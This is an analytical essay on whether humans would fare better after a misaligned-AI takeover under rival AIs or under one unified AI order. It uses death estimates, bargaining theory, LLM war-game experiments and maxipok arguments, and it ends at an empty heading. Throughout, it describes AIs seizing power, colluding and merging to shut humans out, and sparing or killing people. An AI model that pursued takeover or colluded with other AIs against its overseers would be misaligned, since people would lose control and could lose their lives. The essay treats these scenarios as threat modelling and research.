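Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, and explains why the AIs might keep people alive. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would kill everyone as a side effect, perhaps by boiling the oceans, unless it had some reason not to. Keeping people alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually reach in space, so even a very weak preference for human survival could be enough for it to spare people.

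One of Greenblatt's exceptions is an industrial race between AIs that cannot coordinate. Suppose each AI's industry doubles every month. A sole ruler that waits a month to protect people gets everything it wants a month late, but an AI that waits while its rival keeps building ends up with half its rival's industry and may then lose everything. Unity could therefore save people even if the single ruler cared about them no more than each rival did.

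Unity also helps if some AIs do not want to expand quickly. If one of them were the sole ruler, it might leave most of the planet alone. If there are several AIs, one that wants to expand will do so unless the others stop it. But unity does not help with another of Greenblatt's exceptions, an AI so impatient that even a month's delay seems like a large loss.

All of this assumes the AI has some reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance that it has at least a weak reason at about 85%. The AI might itself care slightly about people, or someone else might reward it for sparing them. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* develops a version of the second idea, in which even a misaligned superintelligence might preserve humanity because it expects to meet other observers, such as intelligent aliens.

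Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a powerful AI would preserve humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that people leave many easy things undone. Hardly anyone feeds the nearest anthill, although a little sugar would be enough. Keeping eight billion people alive takes about 800 gigawatts, which is very little for an AI that harvests stars, but the AI would still prefer to use the power for something it cared about more. Sparing Earth would also take effort. If the AI surrounded the Sun with solar panels, it would need to leave a moving gap for Earth's sunlight and direct the panels' waste heat elsewhere.

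Both sides expect a completely indifferent AI with full control to let people die, but they disagree about how likely complete indifference is. Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at 85%, while one reader who replied to him put it at no more than 10–15%, and nobody has a good way to test either estimate.

### Estimates of how many would die

Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction, and that about half of all people would die on average. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk. Most of the rest comes from AIs that want to kill people and from the takeover itself, when an AI that has not yet secured its power may see humans as a threat.

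In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin expects an AI takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. He thinks it would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies can hold deaths down for a while, but deaths rise steeply once these fail. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh what it would lose by sparing people, since AI systems that defy humans today often seem irrational.

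Both estimates are judgements about AI takeover in general, including takeovers by several AIs, so neither gives the risk under a unified order. Some of the deaths would happen while AIs were seizing power, before the choice between conflict and unity arises. Levin's point about resistance is weaker once humans have lost control, because they would have little left to resist with. Still, if either estimate is even roughly right, the illustrative lottery overstates the chance of survival under unity by treating it as certain.

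### What a single decision-maker could prevent

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it can solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. An arms race is costly even if it never leads to war, because every power has to keep spending on weapons as long as the others do. A singleton could also stop powers from wasting most of what they are competing for in a race to colonise space.

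The most developed part of the argument concerns evolution. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines a population in which some agents still have conscious experiences and spend time on art, friendship and play, while others do nothing but work and reproduce. The second group grows faster. If several powers were competing, one that taxed the second group to subsidise the first would fall behind those that did not, and it might drop the policy once it foresaw this. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it could keep the policy forever.

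A misaligned singleton would be as free as an aligned one to protect what people value, but it might not choose to. Humans would also gain little from an orderly settlement of space if they had no share in it. Bostrom's point about arms races applies better to a misaligned ruler, because people benefit from the absence of weapons whatever the reason for it.

War might also end in a unified order. Bostrom suggests that advanced agents could learn to prove to one another that they are permanently committed to an alliance, perhaps by letting others inspect their minds. The winning alliance would then be a kind of singleton, reached by "a costly and risky detour". Humans who survived the war would live under the same sort of rule they could have had without it.

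The same passage also strengthens the coalition argument for rivalry, because weaker agents that join the winning side in time may keep its protection permanently. Humans would still need something to offer and a way to hold an AI to its promises.

### A ruler without rivals

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the choice between one superintelligent system and many "a real dilemma". The interactions of many systems are very hard to predict, but a single system would have absolute power over humanity.

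The economist Bryan Caplan has studied the human version of the second danger. Writing for Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long. Hitler's ended in military defeat, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks a regime's survival depends mainly on succession, which rival states make harder. Unlike a world government, a regime with rivals must either shut out the rest of the world and fall behind, or stay open and expose its future leaders to ideas that weaken their loyalty.

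Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), he says people who want the world to unite against global threats should at least consider the possibility that "unification itself is the greater threat".

An AI ruler would be more secure than any human dictator. It need not die, so it might never need a successor, and it would not depend on soldiers or officials who could turn against it. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* ranks the danger below the most urgent problems because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps, including gaining power over much of the world, but a unified AI order would already have taken them. Bostrom notes that the subjects of a bad singleton would have no other states that could overtake or invade it, take in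 emigrants, or show that a better society is possible.

Defenders of unity can reply that most of these remedies require a better society somewhere else. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, warns that a global totalitarian regime would have no rival to overthrow it or set an example of relative freedom. But a conflict world might not contain a free society either. If one misaligned AI defeated another, the new ruler would care no more about people than the old one did. Emigration could still help, as it does in Thompson's model, but only while borders were stable and people had something the AIs wanted.

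Rivals can also help keep a tyranny in power. Discussing George Orwell's fictional superstates in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes keep power by making their subjects fear foreign enemies. A ruler without enemies would have to find another way to justify its power, though an AI that did not need its subjects' support would not have to justify it.

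Caplan's chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, also gives some reason to think that an AI might be less brutal than human totalitarians. Those governments killed more than 100 million civilians, but they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. An AI with no use for willing servants would lack this motive, although it might be cruel for other reasons. However, even a mild ruler might never improve people's lives, because nothing would pressure it to. People might also never be able to escape its rule.

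### What a spared life is worth

An AI that cared only slightly about people might keep them alive in whatever way used the fewest resources. Letting them keep an ordinary life on Earth would be among the more resource-intensive ways. Greenblatt thinks that even preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. But keeping people in shelters while it boiled the oceans would take less, and keeping only digital copies of their minds might take about a trillionth. Greenblatt counts copying people against their will as death, and Levin groups a tiny remnant living in "zoo-like conditions" with outright extinction.

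How good life would be under the AI can decide the whole comparison. Let B be the value of bleak survival. The illustrative conflict lottery is then worth

(0.05 × 100) + 0.54B − (0.01 × 100) = 4 + 0.54B.

If unity guarantees bleak survival, it is worth B, so it is better than conflict when B is above about 8.7 (the threshold rounded to 9 earlier). If B is 20, unity is worth 20 and conflict 14.8.

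The threshold rises if the unified order might kill everyone. If it spares humans with probability s and causes extinction otherwise, unity is worth sB. It is then better when B is greater than 4/(s − 0.54), provided s is above 0.54.

| Chance that the unified order spares humans | Unity is better if bleak survival is worth more than |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 8.7 |
| 90% | 11.1 |
| 75% | 19.0 |
| 60% | 66.7 |
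| 54% or less | No value is high enough |

The 75% row corresponds to Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction, although his estimate isn't specific to unity. The table keeps the odds under conflict fixed, which may understate the case for unity. If war had a 60% chance of causing extinction instead of 40%, with the chance of bleak survival falling to 34%, the threshold in that row would drop from 19 to about 10. Defenders of unity therefore need to show that a single AI would be considerably more likely to spare people than AIs at war would be, but not that it would be certain to.

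The strength of the case for a unified AI order depends partly on whose lives count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal one, which also includes everyone who might exist later. On the person-affecting view, the expected loss from a war is easy to estimate. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, they have 320 billion years of life between them. If a war had a 40% chance of causing extinction, they would lose 128 billion of those years in expectation.

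But the person-affecting view can also support huge gambles. Bostrom supposes a superintelligence that served people well could raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400 by curing ageing. Someone who wanted only to maximize their life expectancy should then accept almost a 97% risk of death to get it.

If recovery gave each person 1,400 years of life, bleak survival gave 40, and the other outcomes gave none, the conflict lottery would average about 92 years per person, compared with 40 under unity. Conflict would have the higher average as long as recovery gave more than about 368 years. If recovery gave only 60 years, Bostrom's more modest case, conflict would average about 25 years and unity would be better.

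Unity is also the better choice if people care less about the distant future. Suppose they discount each later year by 3%, one of the rates Bostrom uses, and face a constant risk of death that gives the same life expectancies. Unity is then worth about 18 discounted years and conflict about 11, even if recovery would bring 1,400 years of life. Humans who had only just regained some influence after a war might also be unable to cure ageing.

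People care about more than how long they live. Wu thinks having a choice is better than having none, even if humans choose wrongly, because at least they will have fought for their future. Someone who agrees could give bleak survival a low value however comfortable it was. But most people in history had little say in who ruled them, and few seem to have thought this made their lives worthless. A value of 10 or 20 seems reasonable if people could still farm, trade and raise children, but much too high if they spent their lives sealed in shelters.

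## The view that rivalry and unity would leave humans equally powerless

AIs with different goals might make a deal instead of competing if they are clever enough to see that war would waste resources. Humans would then live under a unified AI order however many AIs there were at the start, and they would have little reason to prefer either rivalry or unity. The arguments for rivalry and for unity both depend on the AIs continuing to compete.

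### Why rivals have reason to settle

War is a puzzle for political scientists, because both sides could save its costs by agreeing beforehand to a division that reflects their chances of winning. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considers two states, A and B, that disagree about how to divide something worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs them cA and cB. Fighting is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. If neither likes or dislikes risk, both prefer a settlement that gives A a share x whenever

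p − cA < x < p + cB.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are in dispute over something worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3, so both do better with any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of this range is the sum of the two losses, so more destructive weapons leave more room for agreement. But only the AIs' own losses count, so a war that killed billions of people and did little damage to data centres would leave the range narrow.

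Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide what they are fighting over. Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even without these assumptions, there is an agreement both sides would prefer to war, as long as fighting uses up or destroys things they value. They could draw lots with the same odds of winning as a war and avoid those losses. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

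AIs might make such deals more easily than governments do. Princes once bought and sold land, but nationalism later made this much harder. AIs would not have to worry about offending voters, and they could compensate one another with energy or computing power.

### When many AIs act as one

Yudkowsky goes further, claiming that sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as a single agent, even if someone tries to play them off against one another. The usual reasoning is that they gain by trading. Suppose one AI cares only about what happens near the Sun, another cares only about distant galaxies, and each controls half of both. Each can double its share of the region it cares about by trading away its half of the other.

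The AIs could make the bargain permanent by building a new AI whose goal is to carry out their treaty. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) calls this a "value handshake". (AGIs are AI systems with general abilities comparable to or beyond those of humans.) The new AI might give a weight of 0.6 to one original AI's goals and 0.4 to the other's. Human goals would get no weight, and humans would face one misaligned AI instead of two.

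The claim that many AIs would be no better for humans than one is called "multipolar-unipolar equivalence". It could be true without a merger, since AIs that divided the planet and ignored one another might leave people just as powerless. The version that relies on a merger is partly a prediction that the AIs would agree to one. They might not agree even if they would all profit, just as two companies sometimes fail to agree on a merger that would benefit both.

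Even a complete merger might differ from conquest by a single AI. Suppose each of five AIs independently has a 30% chance of caring slightly whether humans survive. If one AI conquers the rest, there is a 30% chance that the ruler cares. If all five merge and each keeps some influence, the chance that at least one cares is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Greenblatt estimates that sparing humans would take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, so one caring AI could probably secure their survival by giving up very little. But an AI that wanted to harm people could bargain for that too, and people who survived because of one AI's mild preference would still have no say in their future.

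### Who gets a share of the deal

In Fearon's model, each side will accept no less than it could get by fighting. Humans with no chance of winning would have to accept whatever the AIs left them, unless they could help one AI against another. If human help raised AI A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.65, the range of shares A could get in an acceptable settlement would move from 0.5–0.7 to 0.55–0.75. A could expect to gain about 0.05, and could give humans up to that much for their support even if no war took place. Even if humans could change A's chance of winning by only one in a million, their help would be worth far more to A than the billionth of the total that sparing them might take.

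But humans can collect this payment only if they take part in the bargaining and can hold the AI to its promise. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* explains why they might not meet these conditions. Like the colonial powers that excluded the tribe, AIs could exchange far more offers with one another than with people. Each exchange gives the AIs another chance to protect their own interests, so the terms gradually shift in their favour, even if none of them wishes to hurt humans.

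Small losses would compound quickly. If each exchange among the AIs reduced the share they planned to leave humans by 1%, humans would keep 37% of the original share after 100 exchanges and less than 0.01% after 1,000. The AIs might complete all 1,000 before a human negotiator finished reading the first offer.

Speed matters less if humans have something the AIs need. One reader objected to the essay's comparison with colonialism because colonial powers often fought one another and a people's choice of ally could matter. The reader thought the Cherokee had fared much better than the Pequot, but did not claim that colonised peoples generally ended up better off. Humans might also have less to offer an AI than these peoples had to offer the colonisers.

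Being powerless in both futures would not make the two equally good. Suppose the AIs always cut humans out, so the 5% chance of recovery in the illustrative conflict lottery becomes an extra 5% chance of bleak survival. If the AIs fight anyway, conflict is worth

(0.59 × 2) + (0.40 × 0) + (0.01 × −100) = 0.18,

compared with 2 for unity. People would run the risks of war and could gain nothing from it.

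Humans have reason to be indifferent only if the AIs reach a settlement before they do much damage. Suppose a world with several AIs has a 90% chance of an immediate settlement, worth 2, and a 10% chance of the original conflict lottery, worth 5.08. Its expected value is about 2.3, only slightly more than that of a single ruler. The case for indifference therefore depends on the AIs being good at both avoiding war and excluding humans.

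### Why capable AIs might still fight

Clifton and colleagues argue that intelligence alone would not guarantee peace. One reason is that an AI may not know how strong its rival is. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are in a dispute. B can make A a single offer, and war would cost each side 0.1 of the value at stake. B thinks there is an 80% chance that A is weak and would win a war with probability 0.4, and a 20% chance that A is strong and would win with probability 0.8. If A is weak, it will accept a share of 0.3, but if it is strong, it will fight if offered less than 0.7.

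If B offers 0.7, it keeps 0.3 for certain. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 if A is weak and gets a war worth 0.1 if A is strong, for an average of 0.58. B therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 20% risk of war. A can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because it would make the same announcement if it were weak.

AIs might solve this problem by letting rivals inspect copies of them. Complete openness could reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit, so the copies could examine one another in isolation and report only what the bargain requires. DiGiovanni and Clifton develop a mathematical framework for this kind of conditional disclosure in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. In practice, each AI would need proof that its rival's copy was genuine. A whole AI civilisation's willingness to fight might also depend on too many things for anyone to check.

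Better information can make war more likely. Powell points out that this happened in 1939, when Britain grew more certain that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy.

AIs might also be unable to trust each other's promises, especially when power is shifting quickly. Suppose A and B share output worth 1 a year for ten years, and each would lose 1 by fighting a war over it. Today each has an even chance of winning, but after a year A's chance will be 90%. For B, fighting now is worth (0.5 × 10) − 1 = 4. Fighting in the second year would be worth only (0.1 × 9) − 1 = −0.1, so A could take everything from then on. Even if A gives B all of the first year's output, B gets only 1 by waiting, so it does better by fighting now.

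B therefore attacks, although an equal split would have given each 5. A would promise that split today, but it can't stop itself from breaking the promise once it is stronger. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war. AIs that can improve themselves quickly might face such shifts often.

Peace can also be expensive because rivals have to keep paying for weapons. If deterrence costs an AI 0.1 a year, and the AI multiplies the weight of costs by δ for each year of delay, the total cost is 0.1/(1 − δ), which is 1 when δ is 0.9 but 10 when δ is 0.99. A patient AI might therefore decide that one war to eliminate its rival would cost less than deterring it forever. Patience makes an AI gentler towards the people it taxes in Thompson's model, but here it could make the AI more dangerous to its neighbours. AIs that could enforce disarmament would avoid this problem.

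The ability to make binding commitments also creates dangers. If two AIs each commit to fighting for at least 60% of whatever they are dividing before learning what the other has done, no division can satisfy both. Clifton and colleagues suggest that AIs could add a backup procedure to their commitments in case they clash. They also warn that more credible commitments could encourage more threats.

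Finally, some AIs might not mind fighting. Suppose A and B each count half of the other's war costs as a gain. Each one's net cost of war then falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the range of settlements both would accept shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.55–0.65. Clifton and colleagues think it unlikely that war would cost an AI nothing at all by its own standards, but training that rewards AIs for beating opponents could produce a milder form of spite.

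Many of these problems would probably be worst early on, because AIs might be able to start a destructive war before they could inspect one another or build a trustworthy successor. Humans could then face the dangers of conflict first and powerlessness under a unified order later. Humans might also have the most bargaining power early on, while the AIs still depended on human workers.

### Partly aligned allies

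AIs that care somewhat about people could change the bargaining. Another argument in the replies to *A Common-Sense Case* is that AIs that partly share human values could form a coalition around humanity, since they would have more in common than AIs with unrelated goals. The other AIs might then form an opposing coalition out of necessity, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War.

Even if every AI is misaligned, some could form a coalition that protects humans, because an AI can care about people to some extent and still pursue goals that they would reject. But its members might agree on little beyond keeping humans alive. The coalition would also have to avoid defeat, and if it won, it might protect humans without giving them any power.

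### Experiments with current models

Researchers have begun to test how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, behave towards one another in strategic games. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and collected almost 32,000 decisions. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but in a longer match the other player can retaliate.

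Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each cooperated 92–96% of the time in a tournament where they mostly met one another and each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. In the tournaments that also included many simple programmed strategies, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time when that chance was 10%, but only 2.2% of the time when it was 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini kept cooperating when the chance was 75% and died out. These were small models, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of newer models and prompts.

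The models were much less peaceful in a game about war. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini choose each round between attacking and doing nothing. The best result for an agent was attacking alone, followed by peace, then a mutual attack, and finally being the only one not to attack. The game ended at the first attack or after ten rounds. Each model played 20 games in each of four versions, or 320 games in total.

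| Version of the game | Share of games that ended in war |
|---|---:|
| Two agents, length unknown to them | 65% |
| Three agents, length unknown | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told there would be ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents, length unknown, with public messages | 42.5% |

War may have been more common with three agents partly because any one of them could start it. If every agent attacked independently and with the same probability in both versions, adding a third would raise the share of wars from 65% to about 79%. The agents were probably less independent than this, because nearly half of the two-agent wars began with both attacking at once. The effect of messages better supports the idea that AIs would settle, particularly because an agent could promise peace and still attack.

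Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In an earlier simulation with eight AI "nations", described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), no model de-escalated over the course of a crisis either.

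GPT-5.2 lost all of Payne's games against other models when there was no deadline, usually after showing restraint, but won 75% of its games when there was one. When it played a copy of itself without a deadline, neither side used nuclear weapons in 40 turns. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether results from these simulations hold when the setup changes. Its test keeps the rules and payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma fixed while varying the players' personas, the wording of the instructions and the format of their memory. Payne's nuclear crises and Chupilkin's war game may reflect how models respond to stories of confrontation as much as how they would pursue their own goals.

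The models in these games also could not inspect one another's code, sign a binding treaty or build a joint successor, all of which superhuman AIs might use to make peace. The conditions in which they failed to avoid war are therefore closer to the early period that worries Clifton and colleagues than to a mature AI civilisation. None of the games lets two strong players divide the property of a weak one, the deal humans would have most reason to fear.

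## What follows if the aim is to avoid existential catastrophe

Many people who think about humanity's long-term future ask which choice makes an existential catastrophe less likely, rather than trying to work out how good every possible outcome would be. With the illustrative numbers for conflict and unity, conflict clearly makes such a catastrophe less likely.

### Bostrom's definition and his rule

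*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) uses Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that could end "Earth-originating intelligent life" too early, or could destroy its potential for a good future in a way that is both "permanent and drastic". A brutal world regime that collapsed after ten years would not qualify, because humanity could recover, and neither would a permanent but slight loss. The paper criticises maxipok, the principle that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

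Bostrom's argument rests on the size of the future. Suppose civilisation could last for a billion years. Raising the chance that it does by one percentage point adds 10 million years on average, more than almost anything else people could achieve. Bostrom wrote that for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He later recommended maxipok (maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe) to anyone acting out of impersonal concern, but only as a rule of thumb.

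The rule also saves a lot of work, since its users only need to sort futures into two groups. Bostrom acknowledged that this works best when the likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less well when they vary continuously.

### Why maxipok favours conflict

Bleak survival has a value of 2, compared with 100 for recovery, so it loses nearly all of humanity's potential. MacAskill and Assadi describe almost the same future as an example of existential catastrophe. In their version, a misaligned superintelligence disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* the way people have conserved giant pandas.

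The chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is therefore 0% under unity and 5% under conflict, so someone who follows maxipok should choose conflict, however many people die. If conflict led to recovery only one time in a thousand and to extinction otherwise, its expected value would be 0.1, compared with 2 for unity, but someone who follows maxipok should still choose conflict.

Maxipok also gives no guidance if rival AIs would always make deals at humanity's expense. The chance of recovery is then zero in both futures, so the rule gives the same rank to a peaceful order that keeps everyone alive and a war with a 40% chance of killing everyone, though hardly anyone would be indifferent between them.

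### Confusing an OK outcome with survival

In ordinary English, people who are alive, fed and raising children are OK. If "OK outcome" meant survival, unity would win easily, because humans survive 100% of the time under unity and 59% of the time under conflict. (The 59% leaves out the 1% of futures that are worse than extinction, since nobody would call those OK even if people lived through them.)

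| What the chooser tries to maximise | Conflict | Unity | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Chance of avoiding existential catastrophe | 5% | 0% | Conflict |
| Chance of bleak survival or better | 59% | 100% | Unity |
| Expected value, if bleak survival is worth 2 | 5.08 | 2 | Conflict |
| Expected value, if bleak survival is worth 20 | 14.8 | 20 | Unity |

Two people could agree on every probability in the conflict lottery, both say they want to avoid existential catastrophe, and still choose opposite futures, because one is using Bostrom's definition and the other is counting survivors. Much of the disagreement about whether unity is "safer" could come from this ambiguity, and that part would disappear if both people said which they meant.

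Existential catastrophe is easily confused with extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, has some sympathy with people who dislike the word "existential" for disasters that leave everyone in existence. Estimates of deaths add to the confusion. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after an AI takeover at 25%, but the chance of existential catastrophe after a takeover could be close to 100% if the survivors never regained any influence.

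Some people prefer unity without making this mistake. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive at the time may understand Bostrom's definition and still think maxipok is the wrong rule.

The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" can also cause confusion because it includes AI systems. If AIs killed every human and settled the galaxy, intelligent life from Earth would still exist. Greaves points out that such a takeover need not be an existential catastrophe if the AIs created huge numbers of other beings with very good lives. The illustrative values leave out this possibility because they measure only how humans fare. Someone who thought the AIs' own future might be valuable would have to reassess both worlds, considering what the AIs would do with the galaxy as well as whether they would fight over it.

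### Where bleak survival becomes a catastrophe

Anyone who uses maxipok has to decide how large a loss counts as drastic. Greaves suggests comparing it with extinction. Let M be the expected value of humanity's future before some event and B its value afterwards, with extinction worth 0. The event is an existential catastrophe if

(M − B)/M > α,

where α is "a large fraction". Greaves says that 90% would be a possible choice for α and that 50% would also be reasonable.

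If M is 100, bleak survival is a catastrophe when it is worth less than 10 with α at 90%, or less than 50 with α at 50%. Suppose someone thinks life under the AI would be worth 20. The better option for avoiding catastrophe then depends on α, even though the facts and values stay the same. If α is 50%, that life is a catastrophe, and conflict is better because it has a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 0% for unity. If α is 90%, that life is an OK outcome, and unity is better, with a 100% chance compared with 59% for conflict.

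Expected value does not jump in this way. When bleak survival is worth 10, unity is worth 10 and conflict 9.4, and a small change in B changes the comparison only slightly. Greaves accepts that any value of α is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept of existential catastrophe is similarly vague. The arbitrariness matters little when the outcomes are extinction and a flourishing civilisation, but much more when one of the options is close to the threshold.

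The result also depends on when an existential catastrophe is taken to occur. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. Greaves still classes the takeover as an existential catastrophe, because the expected value of the future collapses when it happens. A conflict world is similar, with a 5% chance of escape. Its expected value of 5.08 is about 95% below 100. Both it and the unified order would therefore count as existential catastrophes from the start, and there would be no reason under maxipok to prefer either.

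The comparison of 5% with 0% therefore depends on judging each future by its final outcome. This fits Bostrom's word "permanent", and it is the more useful reading once humans have lost control, because if losing control itself counted as the catastrophe, the catastrophe would already have happened. But a small change in the estimates could then overturn the verdict. If people under the unified order also had a 5% chance of eventually escaping, maxipok would no longer favour conflict.

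Greaves also discusses "existential eucatastrophe", a term Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed for an event that raises the expected value of the future by about as much as it was already worth, or more. Escaping the dictatorship would be one. With the illustrative numbers, the breakdown of a unified order into war would be one too. It would raise the expected value of the future from 2 to 5.08, even though the war would probably never help the humans living through it and would have a 40% chance of killing them all.

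### Do futures fall into two groups?

MacAskill and Assadi argue that caring only about existential catastrophe makes sense if an assumption they call Dichotomy is true. Under Dichotomy, possible futures form two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, with hardly anything in between, and no action can move a future outside them. If people can change how likely each cluster is, and differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the two, then reducing the chance of the low-value cluster is nearly all that matters.

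They turn this into a precise version of maxipok. In the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieved 90% of the greatest possible overall benefit might also have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible benefit from avoiding catastrophe.

Bostrom defended the two-cluster picture by arguing that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. They doubt that societies work this way. An immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments.

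Another defence is that the best ways of using resources could be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, so any future that missed them would be almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, and reject a defence based on an upper limit to value. They object more generally that different groups might divide up the future. If one group used its share in the best ways and the others wasted theirs, the total value could fall anywhere between nearly nothing and the maximum. One forum commenter replied that with a vast number of groups, their differences would average out and most futures would be about equally good, which would bring back something like Dichotomy.

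In a conflict world, there is a serious possibility of a divided future in which humans regain control of one continent or one star system while AIs keep everything else. A value of 100 for recovery is reasonable if recovering societies tend to converge on the best path and can expand freely, but it could be far too high if the borders are permanent.

### Separating the chance of catastrophe from the quality of the future

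MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Use x for the action and b for the baseline, which is what happens without it. The action's total impact is

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

An action's impact on the future has two parts. Existential impact comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and trajectory impact comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

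Their main example is a hypothetical choice about whether to form a strong world government once advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. The government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

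Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives without a world government and 95 if it survives with one. The world government raises the chance of survival from 0.99 to 1, so its existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1. Its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. It therefore makes things worse by 4 points overall, yet following maxipok would mean choosing it. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that people should also try to improve what gets locked in, or delay the lock-in.

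The example is better evidence that a rule about catastrophe can miss large effects than that humans should prefer rival AIs to a unified order. Citizens of the world government in the example keep 95% of the value of the future, so the loss only makes an OK outcome less good. A unified AI order loses 98% of that value, which is itself a catastrophe.

To compare conflict with unity, the formula also needs to distinguish between kinds of catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi measure value relative to a guaranteed catastrophe, so every catastrophe is worth zero. That is harmless in the world government example, where the only catastrophe is extinction. But conflict has a 95% chance of ending in one of several kinds of catastrophe, and unity is certain to end in one particular kind. Treating bleak survival, extinction and a future worse than extinction as equal would ignore the differences among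 outcomes that make up most of the probability.

Let C be the average value of the future if a catastrophe does happen. The extra term is

(1 − Px)Cx − (1 − Pb)Cb.

Here unity is the baseline and conflict is the action. Unity never avoids catastrophe, so it has no K of its own, and 100 can be used instead. The gain from recovery is 0.05 × 100 = +5. Catastrophes contribute 0.08 to the value of conflict (1.08 from bleak survival minus 1 from futures worse than extinction) and 2 to the value of unity, so the extra term is 0.08 − 2 = −1.92. The total is +3.08, which equals the value of conflict (5.08) minus the value of unity (2).

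More than half of the 1.92 points come from the 1% chance of a future worse than extinction. Such a future fits badly into Dichotomy because, at a value of −100, it is as far below extinction as recovery is above it.

The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Differences among catastrophes | Total advantage of conflict |
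|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original numbers | +5.00 | 0.00 | −1.92 | +3.08 |
| The 1% of worst futures become extinction | +5.00 | 0.00 | −0.92 | +4.08 |
| Recovery is worth only 30 | +5.00 | −3.50 | −1.92 | −0.42 |
| Bleak survival is worth 20 | +5.00 | 0.00 | −10.20 | −5.20 |

The existential impact is +5 in every row, so someone who looked only at that column would always choose conflict. But unity is better in the last two rows. In the third, humans recover only partly, and conflict would need recovery to be worth more than about 38 to come out ahead. In the fourth, people have much more to lose from a war. (That row treats a life worth 20 as a catastrophe, which requires a value of α below 80%.)

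### Replies to MacAskill and Assadi

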